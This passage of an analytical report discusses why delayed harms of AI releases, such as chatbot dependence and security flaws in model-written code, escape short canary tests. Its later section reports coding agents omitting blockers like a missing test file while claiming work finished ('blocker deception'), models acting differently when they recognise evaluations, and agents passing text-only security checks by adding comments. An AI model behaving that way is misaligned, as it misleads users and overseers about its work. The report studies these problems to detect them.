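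Even a perfect holdback measures the harm only after most people have been exposed to the new version. If the rate doubled at a service with 900 million users, 900,000 more people would develop the harm by the end of the 26 weeks. To prevent that, the company would have to keep the new version in a small canary for half a year, which would withhold its improvements from everyone else.

### Measuring what users have learned

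Google faced a similar problem with advertisements. Showing more of them immediately raised revenue, but people who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore all advertisements. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate this learned behaviour from the immediate effect.

In the first, Google shows two groups different advertisements for several weeks, then shows both groups the same ones. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned earlier. In the second, Google compares people who have had the new treatment for weeks with a fresh group who first receive it that day. Both groups see the same thing that day, so any difference reflects learning. The fresh group changes daily, which lets engineers follow the learning without ending the experiment.

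A chatbot company could use the first method by giving two groups different versions for two months, then moving both to the same version and asking how they would feel without the chatbot. The method assumes that the learned change lasts long enough to measure and that the people who stay in each group are similar. The first assumption looks reasonable for loneliness, since the difference in Zhao and colleagues' trial persisted two weeks after the break from AI ended. The company would need to survey users or read conversations as well as collect usage data, because more frequent visits could mean that people had learned either to rely on the chatbot or to use it well.

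### Early measures that stand in for later harm

A surrogate is an early measure that predicts a later outcome. Suppose that, in past data, 3 in 1,000 users who receive replies encouraging reliance in their first week become dependent within six months, compared with 1 in 1,000 of those who don't. If a new version raises the share of users who receive such replies from 10% to 20%, the predicted rate of dependence rises from 1.2 to 1.4 per 1,000.

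Detecting that rise directly would take about 510,000 users per group over six months, compared with about 200 users per group over one week to detect the rise in the surrogate.

This saving rests on two assumptions. The new version must affect dependence only through the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict dependence as well under the new version as it did under the old ones. The first fails if the new version also remembers more about each user, which makes it harder to give up. The past association between the surrogate and dependence may also not be causal. Lonely users might both prompt more of these replies and become dependent more often, in which case reducing the replies would help less than the calculation suggests.

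How engaging people find a model in their first session would be a poor surrogate for its long-term value, judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial. Measures of the model's replies look more promising. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark of long conversations in which a simulated user withdraws from other people and comes to depend almost entirely on the chatbot. It tests whether the model reinforces this, and a company can run it before release. The situations are extreme by design, so a good score doesn't show how the model treats someone who is only beginning to rely on it. Some changes in real users may also appear quickly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial with 992 people, using personalised models for five days changed how participants sought advice and shared information.

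Surrogates and long experiments work best together. Google's researchers used their long experiments to build a model that predicted long-term behaviour from short-term measures, including ad quality. Google then applied the findings when it halved the number of ads in its mobile search. A chatbot company could use a few long holdbacks to find out which early measures predict dependence, then check those measures in every canary.

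### Releases that outpace the test

Long comparisons are hard to fit into current release schedules. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a 26-week comparison would span about 15 releases. Not all of these models replace one another, but even with one replacement every six weeks, users outside the holdback would go through four or five versions before the comparison ended. If those users had become more dependent than the holdback, the company would not know which version was responsible, and it would probably have already retired several of those versions.

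The company could instead test a trait that persists across versions. It could randomly assign some users to a warmer personality and others to a plainer one for six months, or give only some of them a long-term memory, and move both groups to each new model as it came out. The comparison would remain valid after each release because both groups would always have the same underlying model. This test would miss harms specific to one version, and it relies on "warmer" meaning much the same thing in each model. But its result would apply to the next release as well as the last, whereas a holdback of a single version measures the effects of a model that nobody else is using.

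## Security flaws and defects in model-written code

A security flaw in model-written code can stay hidden for as long as emotional dependence takes to develop, but engineers can inspect the code as soon as the model writes it. The live metrics of coding assistants record only what programmers do with the code, and programmers who haven't noticed a flaw use the code as if it were sound.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. A developer who asked for the importer would try it on a few archives, see it work and keep it. If an attacker exploits the flaw a year later, the damage occurs on the developer's server, and the company that released the model may never hear of it.

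### What coding metrics record

The acceptance rate is the share of a model's suggested changes that programmers keep. It falls when code looks wrong or fails immediately, but programmers often decide within a minute, before anyone has attacked the code.

Retention is the share of accepted code that is still in place after a day or a month. It falls when programmers have to rewrite code soon after accepting it, but a flaw that nobody has found doesn't lower it. A less secure model version could even score higher, because code that checks its input sometimes rejects valid input, and programmers then edit that code.

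The share of tests passed is a stricter measure, but most tests check whether a program does what its user wants, not whether it withstands an attacker. In one case, Wu and colleagues asked the model Kimi-K3 to rebuild a missing file that imports data from uploaded archives. The model wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug that the checks revealed, and passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests. It failed all four hidden security tests because its code read the uploaded text with default settings, which allow that text to determine which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe setting and passed both sets of tests, but the usual metrics would have rated all three models about equally.

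### What surfaces in three days

Suppose a canary writes 30,000 code changes in three days, and the share with a security flaw rises from 1% under the old version to 1.5% under the new one. The canary's code then contains 450 flaws, compared with 300 in the same amount of code from the control. Suppose also that every flaw has the same chance of discovery each day, and that people find half of all flaws within a year. The share they find within t days is

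1 − 2^(−t/365)

which is 0.57% for three days. Even if the model wrote all its code at the start of the window, people would find only about 2.6 of the canary's flaws and 1.7 of the control's. No test can separate those numbers, because the difference between two counts this small has a standard error of about 2.

A perfect scan of the same code would find all 450 flaws in one group and all 300 in the other. The difference of 150 is about 5.5 times its standard error, far too large to be chance. The scan would need only about 7,750 changes per group for 80% power, which this canary produces in less than a day.

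A team that relied on discoveries would have to wait about 160 days for the same statistical power. If the canary received 1% of traffic and the company had meanwhile released the new version to everyone, that version would by then have added about 800,000 more flaws than the old one.

A median of one year is shorter than most published estimates. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a study of open-source projects by Li and Paxson, in which security bugs in the typical project had a median lifespan of 438 days. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, though it warned that its method probably overstates the delay. Both figures cover only flaws that someone eventually found. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) estimated that, for several programs, developers working on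 the code had at most a 20% chance of coming across a given flaw, even over many releases.

AI models now find flaws much faster than people working alone, so these delays may overstate how long flaws in code written today will go unnoticed. The table shows how many flaws would surface during the three-day canary at different discovery speeds.

| Median time to discovery | Found in canary's code | Found in control's code | Difference, in standard errors |
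|---|---|---|---|
| 218 weeks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 438 days | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 30 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 7 days | 116 | 77 | 2.8 |

A test with 80% power needs a difference of 2.8 standard errors, so the median would have to fall to about a week. The company would also have to learn of every discovery and trace it to the right version.

AI review could help a canary detect a regression sooner if it happened before programmers merged the code. If the AI reviewer caught 30% of the flaws within minutes and the company could count its findings, the difference would be 3.0 standard errors. Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code deletion bug, which gives some reason for optimism about such reviewers. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of programs that AI agents wrote from users' descriptions, found that agents often recognise a security risk and write insecure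 code anyway. The same model might therefore catch flaws in review that it let through when writing the code.

### Testing function and security separately

An offline evaluation can check code directly by running two sets of tests, one to see whether the program works and one to attack it. *BaxBench* (2025) did this with 11 models and 392 tasks, each to write the server side of an application. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues note in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) that the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

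Wu and colleagues built a harder test from 150 vulnerabilities, most of them publicly documented. They removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. The three tasks for each vulnerability were to replace a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but their code was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%.

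These figures do not mean that three quarters of all model-written code is insecure, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and set every task at a place where the original code had been vulnerable. Some models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a smaller study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that gave four models 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of them, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test. A company tracking only the share of tests passed would have seen a large improvement. Security could have improved, worsened or stayed the same, because a high flaw rate is a regression only if the previous version had a lower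 one.

### Comparing successive versions

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each family. They examined 100 answers from each model to each of 119 short programming tasks, which covered 31 types of weakness in five programming languages. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the oldest release did.

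Progress was uneven. The share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5, but was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Google's largest models, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the share that worked but were insecure fell only from about 31% to 28%.

Newer models did worse on several specific weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the study examined most closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space the program set aside for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of this flaw among the newest models.

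In one case, manual inspection showed why. For a text-search task, earlier models wrote code that looked for the exact words the user typed. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek instead wrote code that treated those words as a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. Some regular expressions take so long to match that an attacker can use them to tie up a server. A user trying the new program would probably notice only that the search was more flexible.

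A falling total can therefore hide a serious regression. Suppose that in 30,000 changes, injection flaws fall from 240 to 120 while overflow flaws rise from 60 to 120. The total falls from 300 to 240, a statistically significant improvement, even though overflow flaws have doubled. Their increase is about 4.5 standard errors, so testing each weakness separately would easily detect it, even after correcting for testing all 31 weaknesses.

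The study has only 119 tasks for 31 weaknesses, though, so one or two tasks can determine the result for a weakness. The releases were also often many months apart, so the study cannot show which smaller update introduced a problem.

Veracode, which sells security testing, repeats its own test of model-written code every few months. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the average pass rate had not improved in a year. Vonk (2026) reported in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that it had risen to 62% by October. Three of the four kinds of flaw tested improved by three percentage points or less, so most of the gain must have come from the fourth, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Santos de Moura and colleagues found almost no progress on log injection in any model family,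 but they did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, the two models that led Veracode's ranking. The newest models may have improved, or the two tests may measure different things. Vonk notes that Veracode did not publish how many tasks each category contained, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

Changing a model's instructions can affect security as much as changing the model. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one added sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share with working code fell by 1.5 points. If a company deleted a similar sentence from its assistant's standing instructions, it could nearly halve the share of working and secure code, while its functional tests would show a slight improvement. The same sentence raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's share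 of working and secure code by only 1.1 points, so the effect varies by model.

Randomness in a model's output affects security tests too. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* tested 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a setup three times each, and 22% gave both secure and insecure results.

### Flaws in real repositories

Benchmarks do not show how much flawed code ends up in real software. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that AI assistants had written in 6,299 public projects. They scanned the code before and after each commit and attributed a problem to the assistant only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

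The scanners reported security problems in 5,142 commits, or 1.7%. AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Two of the researchers manually checked a sample of all the reported problems, not just security problems, and judged about 86% of them real. Some of the security problems were risky coding practices that no attacker could yet exploit. In one case, GitHub Copilot added a database query to a Microsoft project that could have let an attacker insert their own commands, and the query stayed there for several weeks.

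Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of all the problems they tracked were still present in the latest versions of the projects. Most of these were matters of style and maintenance, and the problems that disappeared may have done so because someone rewrote the code for another reason, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly people discover security flaws. The study also looked only at AI-written commits and grouped all versions of each assistant together, so we can't use it to determine whether people would have written safer code or whether any update made an assistant worse.

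*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, compared AI-written commits with human ones, and some of its results favour AI. Developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but they reversed OpenHands' commits 34% more often. For all three agents examined, the last commit to a file before a human bug fix was AI-written less often than chance would predict.

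This is good evidence that AI-written code does not cause a wave of quick failures, but much weaker evidence about latent flaws. If an assistant introduces a flaw in January, a person edits the same file in June and someone fixes the flaw in December, the measure attributes the flaw to the June edit. Similarly, people reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-involved commits were smaller than comparable human ones but needed more follow-up changes over time, which a short comparison would tend to miss.

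### The limits of scanners

A company can't check its canary's real output by attacking every customer's program. With permission, it can run a scanner, software that searches code for known insecure patterns, but scanners miss many flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

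In our example, the comparison would still work fairly well if the scanner missed three quarters of the flaws. It would find about 112 flaws in the canary's code and 75 in the control's, a difference of 2.7 standard errors, which gives the test 78% power. False alarms do more harm, as they do when users flag bad answers. If the scanner also flagged 5% of the changes that had no flaws, the test would need about 780,000 changes per group, unless people or another model checked the flagged changes, which would number fewer than 1,600 in each of the example's original groups.

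This calculation assumes that the scanner misses the same share of flaws in both versions. If the new model makes mistakes that the scanner has no rule for, reported flaws could fall while actual flaws rise. Training a model to satisfy the scanner makes this more likely. Wu and colleagues found that some existing security tests checked only the text of the code, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comments. They rewrote the tests to run an attack and observe what the program did.

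Some flaws cannot be found by searching for insecure patterns, because the same code would be correct for a different kind of data. For example, a program may send a customer's address to someone who should not see it. The agents in Wu and colleagues' test almost never avoided such leaks. At least one of the six agents produced secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone, so a second model's review would probably help. But none of them managed the other 56%, and a second model will not correct flaws that it also misses.

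### Obstacles that a model does not report

A coding agent also writes a report on its work, and the report can get worse even if the code does not. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a payment program and run its tests. The agent finds that a file the tests need is missing, makes the change without testing it, and reports that the work is finished. The user sees no problems in the report and accepts the change. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the user might have rejected the change or given it a lower rating, so leaving it out could raise both acceptance rates and ratings.

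OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes a regression of this kind. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden this, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in a separate section, calling it "blocker deception".

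Omissions in an agent's report are easier to detect in a targeted evaluation. If engineers remove a file on purpose, they know what an honest report must mention. To find the same omission in real use, someone would have to read the full session record and compare it with the agent's summary.

OpenAI released both models and added instructions to Codex that it says substantially reduce the omissions. Customers who run the models in other software may need to write similar instructions themselves. The tests could also understate the problem, because a model that suspects an obstacle was planted may be more careful to report it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did.

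### Code that outlasts the model

Rolling back GPT-4o made ChatGPT's new replies less flattering, but withdrawing a coding model leaves its earlier mistakes in customers' programs. In our example, the 450 flaws the canary added would remain after a rollback, including the 150 that the old version would not have added.

To remove these flaws, the company has to tell customers which code to check. If the canary received 1% of traffic, a record of which version wrote each change would narrow the search to 30,000 changes. Without that record, customers would have to check all three million changes the assistant wrote in those three days.

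Current records seldom identify the exact version of the assistant that helped write a piece of code. Liu and colleagues found traces of 29 tools, but could identify AI-written commits only where an assistant had left its name or email address in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. A label such as "Claude" shows which assistant helped but not which model or system prompt it was using, and an update to either can affect security. An assistant could add the exact versions to each commit automatically. The company's logs are a useful backup, but they can't be used to trace code that a developer later copies into another project.

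With such records, a company could also compare versions by the flaws discovered months later, as long as the code was the same age. If people find half of all flaws within a year, they find only about 5.5% within 30 days. A model whose code is a year old would then have about nine times as many known flaws as an equally safe model whose code is a month old.

Where no records exist, the flaws themselves may help locate other affected code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which studied 1,000 leading GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, apparently because their developers had used the same models. AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files and projects when review was shallow. Someone who finds one of these passages can search public code for the others, but only the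 owners of private code can search it.
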